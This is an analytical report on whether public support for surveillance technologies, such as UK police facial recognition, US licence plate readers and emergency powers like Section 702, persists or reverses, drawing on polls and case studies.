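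Some findings hint that people are resigned to the technology, but none measures this well. In focus groups for the Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026), Londoners treated AI as inevitable. In the Home Office survey, 4% said they would completely avoid an area with live facial recognition, and another 17% would consider avoiding it or spend less time there. Only 11% opposed police use of facial recognition, so at least a tenth of respondents would think about staying away from the cameras without saying that they oppose the technology. Most (67%) said the cameras wouldn't affect whether they entered the area, though they don't necessarily all approve of them.

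### Most people have not lived with the cameras yet

The flat figures for comfort are weaker evidence against status quo bias than they look. Under the rule derived earlier from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, support would rise from 79% to 97% if live facial recognition became the status quo. Support did not rise by anything close to that. But in January 2025, only 11% of people who knew that police used facial recognition had seen or heard of its use in their own area, so for everyone else the status quo was still an area without it.

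If deployment raised support by 18 points among the tenth of people who knew about local use, national support would rise by about 2 points, too little for Ritchie and Gray's surveys to detect. A national survey could therefore easily miss a large change in opinion in the towns where police use the vans, even though it can rule out a large change across the country.

London should be a better test because its police use facial recognition more. Support there fell in the latest year, but London had a police scandal at the same time, and MOPAC did not compare London with a similar city without the cameras.

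Researchers could use the 40 new vans to make that comparison, with towns still waiting for a van as control areas. The Home Office survey included extra people from South Wales, where the police have been among the leading users of facial recognition, but it covered only one date.

Awareness of police facial recognition seems to be growing. In the Home Office survey, 25% of people had heard a lot or a fair amount about it. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, based on a later poll about the 40 vans, reports 52% on a similar measure. The polls used different samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real increase. If so, many people learned about the technology without becoming more favorable toward it. Support was 64% in both polls, for police use in general in the Home Office survey and for the vans in the Ipsos poll. Opposition was 11% in the Home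 Office survey and 17% in the Ipsos poll.

Some support for police facial recognition may rest on a mistaken belief that Parliament has already set limits on it. Ritchie and Gray found that only around 10% of people felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when it is used. Knowledge was even lower in 2020, when many people in their focus groups thought the technology existed only in films. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a survey of more than 2,000 adults in June 2025, found little awareness of how little regulation there is. The government has promised a specific law, but police expanded live facial recognition without one. News about the lack of a specific law could reduce support even if the cameras worked as before.

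### How to find almost any trend

People who want to show that opinion has changed can choose from several British surveys that look comparable. In September 2019, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, published *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019), a survey of 4,109 adults. According to the Home Office, it found that around 70% supported police use in criminal investigations. A month later, The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019) reported that almost two in three people disagreed with police using artificial intelligence such as facial recognition to identify suspects.

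Neither result shows what people thought of facial recognition in every setting. Comparing the October 2019 poll with the Home Office's 64% would suggest that support had about doubled, but starting with the Ada Lovelace Institute's 70% would suggest a fall of 6 points. A later survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, published in 2025, found that 91% thought facial recognition was beneficial for policing. Comparing the 70% with that figure instead would suggest a rise of 21 points.

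The 91% and the 64% come from surveys published in the same year, and they are easy to reconcile because a person can think that facial recognition helps to catch criminals and still not want the police to have it. In the Home Office survey, 75% said that it makes catching criminals easier, but 68% were concerned that someone could misuse or hack it and 49% were concerned about false identification. Belief in the benefits and concern about the risks could therefore grow at the same time.

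Mentioning artificial intelligence may explain part of the difference between the 2019 polls. The Police Foundation found in 2026 that 40% of Londoners opposed police use of AI in general and 33% supported it. But at least 60% supported almost every specific use it described, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders.

People also object less to live facial recognition when they think about particular crimes. The Home Office asked all survey respondents whether police should use it to find criminal suspects, and 8% said it was never acceptable. When it then listed offenses, only 30% of this group still rejected it for all of them, and 54% accepted it for murder. They answered both questions in the same 15-minute survey, so the difference isn't evidence that acceptance grew over time.

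### Support depends on who people are and whether they trust the police

Support averages around 80% but varies widely between groups. In late 2022, support for using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals was 88% among Londoners aged 65 and over but 74% among those under 25. It was 87% among Asian Londoners, 75% among Black Londoners, 72% among people from mixed ethnic backgrounds and 58% among LGBT+ Londoners. A majority of every group was in favor, and Police Professional reports that this was still true in early 2025.

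Much of this pattern matches trust in the Met. In the year to March 2026, Asian Londoners were more likely than average to trust the force, while Black, mixed-ethnicity and LGBT+ Londoners were less likely to. Trust doesn't seem to explain everything, though, since LGBT+ Londoners were 14 points below average on trust but had been 22 points below average on facial recognition in 2022.

The Home Office survey shows the same link across England and Wales:

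| Trust in the police | Support police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

Even among people who didn't trust the police at all, only 39% opposed facial recognition, and nearly a third took neither side. Across the whole sample, Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose it, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid areas where police used live facial recognition. Asian respondents were among those more likely to call live facial recognition for finding suspects "never acceptable", although Asian Londoners had been more supportive than average in 2022. The Home Office warns that other variables may explain such differences, and the questions and areas also differed from those in 2022.

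If trust in the police affects support for facial recognition, a force could run an accurate system for years and still lose support because of how its officers behave elsewhere. This makes an opinion ratchet less likely, since people who are used to the technology can still stop trusting the police who operate it.

### Scotland and the United States

Police in Scotland had not decided whether to use live facial recognition when they asked the public about it. Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland* reports that 49% were comfortable with it and 48% uncomfortable. Comfort was much higher in England and Wales, at 80%, but differences between the surveys are a more likely explanation for the gap than experience of the cameras. Police Scotland stressed that it would still need a formal consultation using recognized polling methods, so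 the people who answered may not represent Scots in general. Comfort across the UK was also already 79% in 2020, when many people hardly knew that the technology existed.

In the United States, several governments banned police facial recognition and later permitted some use of it. New Orleans banned its police from using it in December 2020, but in July 2022 the city council allowed it again for investigating violent crime. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, but a year later the state passed a law that let them use it under certain conditions. Each ban was the status quo when lawmakers eased it, less than two years after adopting it.

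These reversals show that a ban can be as easy to reverse as a camera program, but they don't show that the public changed its mind. Elected officials made both decisions without a referendum, at a time of concern about violent crime. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 56% of American adults trusted law enforcement to use facial recognition responsibly. In 2021 it asked whether widespread police use would be good or bad for society, and 46% said good, 27% said bad and 27% weren't sure. Because the two questions differ, comparing the answers doesn't show whether American support rose, fell or, as in Britain, stayed flat.

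## Why are American cities removing license plate readers?

Nearly 300 American local governments have dropped license plate readers since the start of 2025, many of them after residents learned who else could search the records. National support for the cameras has apparently fallen too, contrary to what an opinion ratchet predicts. But the removals amount to only about 6% of the largest supplier's customers.

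### How the network works

That supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017. Its cameras usually stand on solar-powered poles beside a road and photograph the back of every passing car. Software reads the plate and records the make, model and color, so an officer can search for a red pickup without knowing its plate number. When police link enough cameras, they can reconstruct where a vehicle has been over days or weeks (Seets, 2026, *What We Know*).

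Each police department chooses which other agencies can search its records. If it joins the national lookup, an officer in another state can trace a car through its cameras. The system logs which agency made each search and the reason the officer gave. Until August 2026, the system kept departments' records for 30 days by default.

Flock's network grew quickly. In 2022 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, cited Flock's figures of 1,400 cities and more than a billion vehicles photographed a month. By August 2026 the network had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and scanned over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley that Gioino (2026) describes in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies had contracts with Flock.

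Plate readers are older than Flock. Axios' *The growing fight over Flock cameras* (2026) reports that several companies' readers had operated in southwestern Pennsylvania for over a decade before reports of misuse elsewhere drew attention to them. People may have raised few objections because they knew little about the cameras. In *Community Support for License Plate Recognition*, Merola, Lum and colleagues (2014) surveyed a random sample of 457 residents and found substantial support for many uses but little knowledge of the technology.

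### How many places have left?

Several groups keep count, and nearly all of them campaign against the cameras. Common Dreams (2026) cites a tally by the information project Ban Flock Cameras, and TechSpot (2026) cites one by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. The newest tally is from the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers. The last column compares each total with Flock's roughly 5,000 customers.

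| Compiled by | What it counts | Period | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | Flock contracts ended | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 | 1.6% |
| Secure Justice | Flock contracts ended, suspended or not renewed | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 | 4.3% |
| Institute for Justice | Local governments that canceled or didn't renew with any supplier | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 | 5.7% |

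The shares are approximate because Flock says only that it has "more than 5,000" customers and the Institute for Justice's list also covers other suppliers. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company, but it includes a few that canceled before installing any, and it seems to include the city of Newburgh, New York, twice.

Most of the growth came in a few weeks. Secure Justice logged 90 departures in August 2026, about four times as many as in July. The Institute for Justice lists at least 59 for September and 30 for the first three weeks of October, so the pace may have slowed, though recent cancellations can take time to reach the list. Departures continued in November, when San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

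Flock says new city partnerships have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in the first eight months of the year. If Flock was including all of those, it would have gained about 1,650 cities, a third of its customer base, but it gave no figure for new customers. It may be using "nonrenewals" to mean only contracts that ran out. That would exclude early terminations, which made up 21 of the 30 cases from October on the Institute for Justice's list.

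Some cities also cancelled their contracts because of decisions by state governments. In *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, Smalley (2026) reports that in late August Florida barred plate readers from state highways and Texas stopped its agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Panama City, Florida, then ended its contract because of the highway rule, and Hewitt, Texas, ended its own because it had lost state money.

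### Promises and audit logs

Michael Canfield, the police chief of Mountain View, California, designed the city's license plate reader pilot so that immigration authorities and out-of-state agencies couldn't use the data. An audit later found that the system had not enforced those limits and that federal agencies had accessed it without authorization. The city shut down all 30 cameras, and days later, in February 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* quotes Mayor Emily Ramos asking "what vendor would we allow to violate state law."

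Santa Cruz, California, had a similar experience with its eight cameras. State law forbids cities to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but city officials learned that Flock's national network had been receiving Santa Cruz's data. Audits also found searches by other California police departments that seemed to concern immigration. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that council member Susie O'Hara grew more worried with each discovery. On January 7, 2026, an immigration agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis, which convinced O'Hara that Santa Cruz should end its contract with Flock. Six days later, the council voted to end the contract, which was less than two years old.

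In Flagstaff, Arizona, the police tried to keep their 36 cameras by tightening the rules. They opted out of national and statewide lookups, shared data with only two local agencies and cut retention from 30 days to 14. At a council meeting in December 2025, residents still spoke mostly against the cameras, and several brought up a search by Texas sheriff's deputies for a woman who had had an abortion. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped stronger safeguards would be enough but concluded that the community had lost trust in Flock, and the council ended the contract.

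Monthly audits in Tempe, Arizona, found no misuse of the city's license plate readers, and its police said the cameras had helped them solve crimes. In early August 2026, the city stopped sharing data automatically with other agencies and opened a public transparency portal. On August 26 it turned the Flock cameras off anyway and said it wouldn't look for another supplier. Mayor Corey Woods said "the risk of misuse is too great." Three hours later Cave Creek, a small Republican-leaning town nearby, dropped Flock too, because its officials had concluded that they couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once data left the town. At least ten places in Arizona had dropped or restricted Flock within a year, before the state's voters passed Proposition 319 against speed cameras.

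Tempe gave up its license plate readers even though audits had found no wrongdoing by its own police. People seem to have given more weight to what police did elsewhere than to the city's clean record. That is reasonable when cities share a network, because an officer hundreds of miles away may be able to search the same records. But Tempe had already cut off automatic sharing, so the remaining risk came mostly from its own police.

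### What set off the reversals

Concern about immigration enforcement drove much of the early opposition. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts, but in August 2025 Flock admitted to a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection. It later acknowledged another with Homeland Security Investigations. Langley said some public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information." Flock ended both pilots and says Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no direct access. However, audit logs show that local officers ran searches and gave "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason, apparently on behalf of federal agencies.

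Local police elsewhere could also search the network for purposes that a city would never have approved. Besides the abortion case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that many departments had searched the network in connection with protests. The Washington Examiner's *Police surveillance is not just for emergencies, no matter what they say* cites the same group's finding that police used plate readers for noise complaints, background checks and verifying whether schoolchildren's parents lived in the district. This is function creep, in which cameras bought for one purpose, such as finding stolen cars, are used for others.

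Then, in August 2026, the Washington Post found more than 50 officers who had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, some of them to track former partners. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted one officer on 100 felony charges. Fifty officers is a small number compared with the thousands of departments that use the cameras, but anyone with a former partner, whatever their politics, can imagine being tracked.

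That probably helped the opposition spread. The places that left Flock before February 2026 included liberal college towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon. By September the critics included the Republican governors of Florida and Texas, and both Hawley, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, on the left, were pursuing the company in the Senate.

Some officials found that they had misinformed their residents. The police chief in Bellingham, Massachusetts, had told the public that the system was "a license plate reader only." During an investigation, his department learned that the cameras included Free Form, an AI tool that searches video using plain-language descriptions. *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Bellingham decided to stop using the cameras. The Center Square (2026) reports that several Wisconsin agencies dropped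 Flock after learning that the company kept data for five years and sold it as a traffic analytics product. The sheriff of Racine County, who had understood that data would be kept for 30 days, said, "This is not what we agreed to."

Mistakes by the cameras played a smaller part. An inspector general's audit found that in two months Los Angeles police had investigated 161 car owners because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. The department declined to renew its contract in July 2026, but it stressed a dispute over who owned the data. It was still negotiating with the company in September.

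### Plate readers, or what police did with them?

A city that objects only to how others use its data might look for a supplier that gives it more control. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, gave its police 120 days to find one, and its mayor said the city was "not against the technology." But when Englewood, Colorado, canceled with Flock, it also rejected cameras from a competitor, Axon, and Albany, California, turned down Motorola's. El Paso shut down its 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without the council's approval.

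Polls from 2026 show mostly opposition, but they asked about different things:

| Date | Pollster | Question about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Cygnal | Automatic license plate readers | 56% | not given |
| August | YouGov | Cameras in people's own communities | 38% | 46% |
| September (published) | National Policing Institute | Police use in people's own communities | 35% | 54% |
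| September | Navigator Research | Police use of Flock cameras | about 30% | about 53% |

Differences between the pollsters and their questions could account for part of the table's drop in support from 56% to 30% in two months. Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm, asked about the technology in general, while Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), from a progressive pollster, named a company that was then heavily covered in the news. The Navigator figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published 23-point margin and 17% unsure.

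The best evidence of a change comes from YouGov. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026) reports that a majority of YouGov's respondents were in favor a year earlier, so support fell by at least 12 points if the question stayed the same. The 2026 survey covered 20,000 people, so its sampling error is under 1 point, and any change in wording is a bigger concern. It also covered the whole country, including places without cameras, so it can't show how opinion changed in the cities that had them.

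The San Diego Police Department's *Crime & Tech* (2023) reports on a survey of 914 adults taken before the city council voted to remove the cameras. If the police used plate readers, 42% expected to feel safer and 13% less safe. Most were at least somewhat comfortable with every use listed, from finding missing children (83%) to enforcing parking and traffic laws (62%). But the survey asked only about use by the city's own police, not about searches by federal agents or police in other states. Residents could therefore have held the same views right up to the council's vote.

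Acceptance also depended heavily on purpose in the national survey of 1,435 adults by the National Policing Institute, a research organization. *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that 88% accepted plate readers for finding missing or abducted children, but only 18% accepted them for monitoring protests. Since 54% opposed police use in their community, at least 42% must have opposed police use and still accepted the cameras for finding children (88 + 54 − 100). These people's wishes are hard to satisfy because a camera can only spot a kidnapper's car by photographing other people's cars too.

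Police1's *Survey* (2026) adds that nearly 60% of respondents in the same survey would keep existing programs. At least 14% therefore opposed the cameras but didn't want to remove them. That looks like status quo bias, but it could also reflect a desire for reform, since 57.5% said their support would rise if their police adopted the safeguards they had chosen from a list. Independent audits were the most popular safeguard.

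Other answers suggest that many people dislike the data collection itself. When Navigator asked voters for their top three concerns, about a third chose collecting information on people not suspected of a crime, and as many chose collecting it without consent. Fewer than a quarter chose stalking. In the Center Square's October poll of 2,527 registered voters, 25% said the cameras create too much risk to privacy, but 39% would allow them for serious crimes or emergencies, and another 29% thought they were worth using.

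Most Americans seem to accept plate readers for some purposes, while perhaps a quarter reject them altogether. Opinion probably turned more because of uses people hadn't agreed to than because of the cameras themselves, but a national poll conducted only once can't prove that.

The council votes can't settle the question either, because they reflect organized opinion, including who turns up, who writes to the mayor, and what officials think will lose them votes. A police chief in Staunton, Virginia, described his city's critics as "a group of local citizens," and most such campaigns begin with a group like that. When cities canceled in 2025, YouGov was finding a national majority in favor, so the first cities to leave may have been unusual, or their councils may have heard mainly from opponents. By the autumn of 2026, opponents were ahead in several national polls, so councils were less likely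 to be defying their residents. At least eight of the 30 decisions in October came from police chiefs or sheriff's offices, who would normally be the technology's strongest supporters.

### The case for keeping the cameras

Most users of license plate readers have kept them. Dunwoody, Georgia, has had Flock cameras since 2019. Its council twice delayed a vote on renewing the contract because of concerns about security, privacy and company employees' access to private cameras. The city recently renewed the contract after negotiating extra safeguards. In support of the cameras, Mayor Lynn Deutsch cites shoplifting, which she says has closed stores and eliminated hundreds of jobs.

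Officials who use the technology have generally been happy with it. CLOSUP's *Assessment of investment in license plate readers* reports a University of Michigan survey of the state's local governments in 2024, before the backlash. Of those whose police had plate readers, 83% agreed that they were a worthwhile investment. Flock's cameras helped police find the body of the suspect in the Brown University shooting. The company says its cameras helped with about a million investigations in 2025 and helped locate about 10,000 missing people in a year. These are Flock's own totals, and "helped with" doesn't mean that the police would otherwise have failed. But removing the cameras surely has some drawbacks, as Tempe's mayor acknowledged.

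Flock has changed its system several times. It stopped giving federal agencies access to the state and national lookups, and it added filters that block searches for immigration or reproductive health terms where state law forbids such searches. Officers must now choose an offense type from a menu, though O'Hara objected that an officer could pick a more "palatable" one. In August 2026 the company cut default retention from 30 days to seven and began requiring a case code for searches. Langley said images would disappear from "the customer's database" after a week, with exceptions for evidence. It isn't clear that this answers the complaint in Wisconsin about data the company kept for itself.

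Langley also argues that Flock didn't create police abuse but was the first company to make it visible. This argument has some merit. Investigators could find the stalking cases and immigration searches partly because the system logs every search, and a plate reader with worse records might have had just as much misuse and no scandal. So the number of known cases is a poor guide to whether Flock's cameras are easier to abuse than its competitors'.

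The reforms match what people say they want. CivicScience (2026) found that 52% of adults with an opinion supported requiring case numbers for every search, compared with 43% who supported canceling contracts. Yet Flagstaff and Tempe removed their readers even after tightening their own rules, while Dunwoody negotiated safeguards and kept its readers. Safeguards may work better before people lose trust, but three cities are far too few to show this.

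### Leaving was fairly easy

Tempe's contract was worth $80,000, a small sum for a city, and Flock is responsible for taking down the cameras. No project like Gothenburg's rail tunnel depended on the cameras. A council that wanted to end its contract could give notice or let it run out, and some councils covered the cameras with bags in the meantime.

Departures also make the network less valuable to those who remain. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the tool had become "less useful" after other local governments stopped using it. While the network was growing, each new member gave others a reason to join. This effect can reverse, though only 6% of customers have left so far.

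When a city leaves a license plate reader network, its residents can still be recorded by cameras in neighboring towns. The city of Newburgh voted to end its contract, but the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras, so anyone who drives from the city into the town still passes them.

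## Does surveillance introduced in an emergency outlast its support?

Most of the temporary surveillance powers that Congress created after September 11, 2001 outlasted the surge of public support behind them. COVID-19 contact-tracing apps mostly didn't, as several governments shut theirs down within about three years. France's trial of AI video analysis around the 2024 Olympics is closer to the American case, since parliament has extended it to the end of 2030.

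### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known argument that emergencies leave governments with lasting powers comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. Higgs studied how the American government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. It took on new powers quickly in each crisis and gave up only some of them afterward, so it ended up larger than it would have been if its earlier, slower growth had continued.

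A ratchet should be measured against the growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose a city has 100 cameras and adds 5 a year. An emergency raises the number to 200, and four years after the emergency began, the city has cut back to 130. Without the emergency it would have had 120, so the ratchet accounts for only 10 of the 30 extra cameras.

Higgs gives two reasons why the retreat is incomplete. In a summary for Econlib, an online economics library, he writes that wartime powers became established in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from World War II. His second reason is that crises shifted the prevailing ideology in favor of bigger government. The first reason describes a policy ratchet, and the second resembles an opinion ratchet, although Higgs means the broad ideology of a period and not answers to a poll question.

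The theory is hard to refute, because Higgs expects some powers to end and others to stay. Whether it holds also depends on what one measures. The Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's work, notes that the federal government had 1.9 million employees in 1950 and 3 million in 2024. The country's population more than doubled, so federal employees per resident fell. But a government can watch more people with fewer staff, so tracking which particular powers ended is more useful here.

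### American opinion after September 11

Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002 for *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). Even then, only 45% agreed that people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, while 55% preferred to protect freedoms despite some risk. People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties, but those who distrusted the government were less willing, even when they felt threatened.

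Three polling organizations have repeated their own questions about this trade-off:

| Pollster | View | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | The average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism | 29% (1997), 55% (September 2001), 40% (2011) |
| Gallup | The government should take all necessary steps against terrorism, even if it violates basic civil liberties | 47% (January 2002), 25% (2011), 30% (2015) |
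| AP-NORC | The government sometimes has to sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism | 64% (2011), 54% (2021) |

In 2011, agreement ranged from 25% to 64% depending on the question, so only the change within each row means much. Most of those changes are declines, contrary to what we would expect if opinion ratcheted.

Pew's figures offer some support for Higgs's claim about beliefs. Agreement rose by 26 points between 1997 and September 2001 and had fallen by only 15 points ten years later. But 1997 may be too favorable a baseline for Higgs, because opinion had already risen and fallen once before then. The Los Angeles Times asked a similar question just after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995 and found 49% in agreement, and Pew found 30% a year later. The 40% in 2011 could reflect a continuing fear of terrorism as easily as a lasting change in beliefs.

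The emergency also makes before-and-after comparisons harder. A terrorist attack raises support just before launch, whereas the dispute in Stockholm lowered it. Support may then fall because people are less afraid, even if they have no complaint about the new power.

### After Snowden

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave Americans a reason to reconsider. Pew found that approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014, while disapproval rose from 44% to 53%. This case roughly fits the second half of the test for an opinion ratchet, and support did not hold. But many Americans had not known about the programs before the disclosures, so they had little chance to get used to them.

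The change in people's broader priorities didn't last. In October 2010, 32% of Americans told Pew they worried more that anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting civil liberties than that they didn't do enough to protect the country. That share reached 47% in July 2013 but fell to 28% in December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino. American opinion on surveillance seems to shift in either direction in response to recent events.

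### Which American powers ended?

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, put an end date on 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. By then, the share of Americans who told Pew they thought they would have to give up liberties had fallen to around 40%. The powers outlasted the emergency mood, but Pew didn't ask about any particular provision, so its poll can't show that the public wanted these ones to end.

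Congress kept renewing the other two, along with a third power it had added in 2004. One let investigators obtain business records, another allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the third allowed surveillance of suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a group. All three lapsed in March 2020, after more than 15 years, although the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun. In May, the House was preparing to vote on a renewal when President Trump threatened a veto.

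The National Security Agency (NSA) used the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the program in 2015. Policy followed opinion, since a majority had come to disapprove of the program. But a federal appeals court had ruled the month before that the law didn't authorize the program, and the power was about to expire, so Congress had to act anyway.

### Section 702

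Section 702, added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, is the most important power still in dispute. It lets the NSA obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. The NSA also collects messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners. The government estimates that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

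AP-NORC has asked about something close to the Section 702 power, reading emails between people outside the US without a warrant. In 2011, 47% were in favor and 30% against. In 2021, 27% were in favor and 46% against. Congress had already renewed Section 702 twice by 2021, and renewed it again in 2024. That the power stayed despite a 20-point fall in support is good evidence of a policy ratchet.

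Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Public opinion doesn't seem to have been the immediate cause. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that members of both parties helped defeat a temporary extension. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he couldn't get passed.

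The surveillance continued anyway, because a court authorizes the collection for a year at a time and the law lets each authorization run its full term even if Section 702 lapses. Companies must therefore keep handing over data until March 17, 2027. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court, but McDaniel reports that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

Support among politicians has partly recovered too. Sledge reports that the leading Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing in November 2026 to renew the law before the new Congress takes over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to renew it through the annual defense bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing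 critic who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning them.

### Contact-tracing apps

Contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that the apps could warn people if someone they had met tested positive for COVID-19. Altmann and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US in March 2020, before any of these countries had a national app. About three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install a contact-tracing app.

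In some places, far fewer people installed contact-tracing apps than had approved of them. France's first app had fewer than 3 million downloads in its first four months, in a country of about 67 million people. Garrett and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in Australia, where they surveyed two representative samples before the government launched its COVIDSafe app and two more afterward. Most people had accepted the idea of tracking, but many who accepted it never used the app. Acceptability can therefore greatly overstate what people will do once a system exists. The gap doesn't prove that people turned against tracking, because installing an app takes more effort than approving of one.

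Singapore's TraceTogether, which launched in March 2020, is a better test of trust. The government had said it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents were using the app or a wearable token, a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already obtained it in a murder case. The criminal procedure code had always allowed this, so this wider use required no new law.

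After public criticism, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that let police access the data only when investigating seven categories of serious crime. The new law was stricter than the existing one but looser than the original promise. In Western Australia, where police had obtained data from a check-in app in two investigations, the state parliament banned such access altogether.

Use of TraceTogether kept growing after the minister's admission, but this is weak evidence of acceptance. From mid-2021, people needed the app or token to enter many public places. Even those who felt betrayed needed it to buy groceries, so the usage figures don't distinguish approval from resignation.

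Singapore stopped requiring TraceTogether, its contact-tracing program, at most places in April 2022 and ended it in early 2023. The government deleted the data, except for records from a murder case, but kept the ability to restart the system if a dangerous variant appeared. Australia closed its COVIDSafe app in August 2022, after the app had found only two cases that human contact tracers missed. England and Wales closed their app in April 2023, and Germany's stopped issuing warnings around the same time.

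### France's Olympic experiment

In May 2023, France authorized a trial of software that analyzes live video from security cameras and alerts staff to dangers such as a fire, a weapon or a dense crowd. The law didn't allow the software to identify faces. The official reason for the trial was the 2024 Olympics, but it also covered other large events and was due to run until March 31, 2025, more than six months after the Games. The Olympics are a planned event, not an emergency, but governments can use them in much the same way to justify exceptional security.

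The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, let the experiment go ahead. In June 2024, about a month before the Games, the national human rights commission set out its concerns and described the software as continuing a project that the authorities were already pursuing (CNCDH, 2024). If so, France might have adopted the software later even without the Olympics, and by Higgs's standard the ratchet would be smaller than it looks.

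An independent committee found that the software generally worked well for spotting intrusions, traffic problems and crowd density. Results were uncertain for crowd movements and uneven for abandoned objects and guns. The software did very badly at detecting fires and people who had fallen. The committee concluded that the experiment's design didn't infringe on civil liberties.

Two senators reviewed the same experiment in February 2025 and found the results too limited to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it, according to the Sénat's summary of their *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025). They saw praise for the technology from the Paris police, the national and Paris transport operators and the city of Cannes as one reason to extend the experiment. Extending an inconclusive trial can be sensible, but it makes the end date less meaningful, because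 both good results and inconclusive data become reasons to keep the system running.

Parliament's first attempt at an extension failed. Legislators added the extension to a bill on transport security, and in April 2025 the court struck it out because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The court objected to the procedure, not to the surveillance. The original power had already expired by then, so the experiment had legally stopped, but only temporarily.

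The next extension, in the legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, ran into 2027. In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the member responsible for the bill argued that the first trial had been too rushed to show what the technology could do. The member also pointed out that the extension would end before the 2030 Games.

A broad public-order law, Ripost, closed that gap in 2026. Deputies had removed the extension from the bill, but the government got it restored, and the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) sets the new end date at December 31, 2030. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026), Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez called the software "indispensable" and said the experiment should be made longer and wider. Parliament passed the law in July, and RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the constitutional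 court upheld most of it on August 14.

La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigns against the software, reports in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the experiment now covers more places and longer periods. Authorities could previously use the software only for specific events, such as concerts and football matches. They can now also use it around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each permit can last three months instead of a few weeks, and authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The software could therefore run almost continuously in some places.

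La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, and the sequence fits that description, though not every step succeeded. Supporters also wanted to legalize similar software in supermarkets, but negotiators from the two houses dropped that proposal from the Ripost law.

The experiment will have run about four times as long as Parliament first planned. These decisions don't show whether the French public got used to the software, because only repeated polls could show that.

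### Counting what ended

| Measure | Started | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 provisions of the Patriot Act | 2001 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Two other provisions of the Patriot Act | 2001 | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Surveillance of suspects with no known group | 2004 | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | 2008 | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |
| Contact-tracing apps in Singapore, Australia, Germany, and England and Wales | 2020 | All closed by 2023 |
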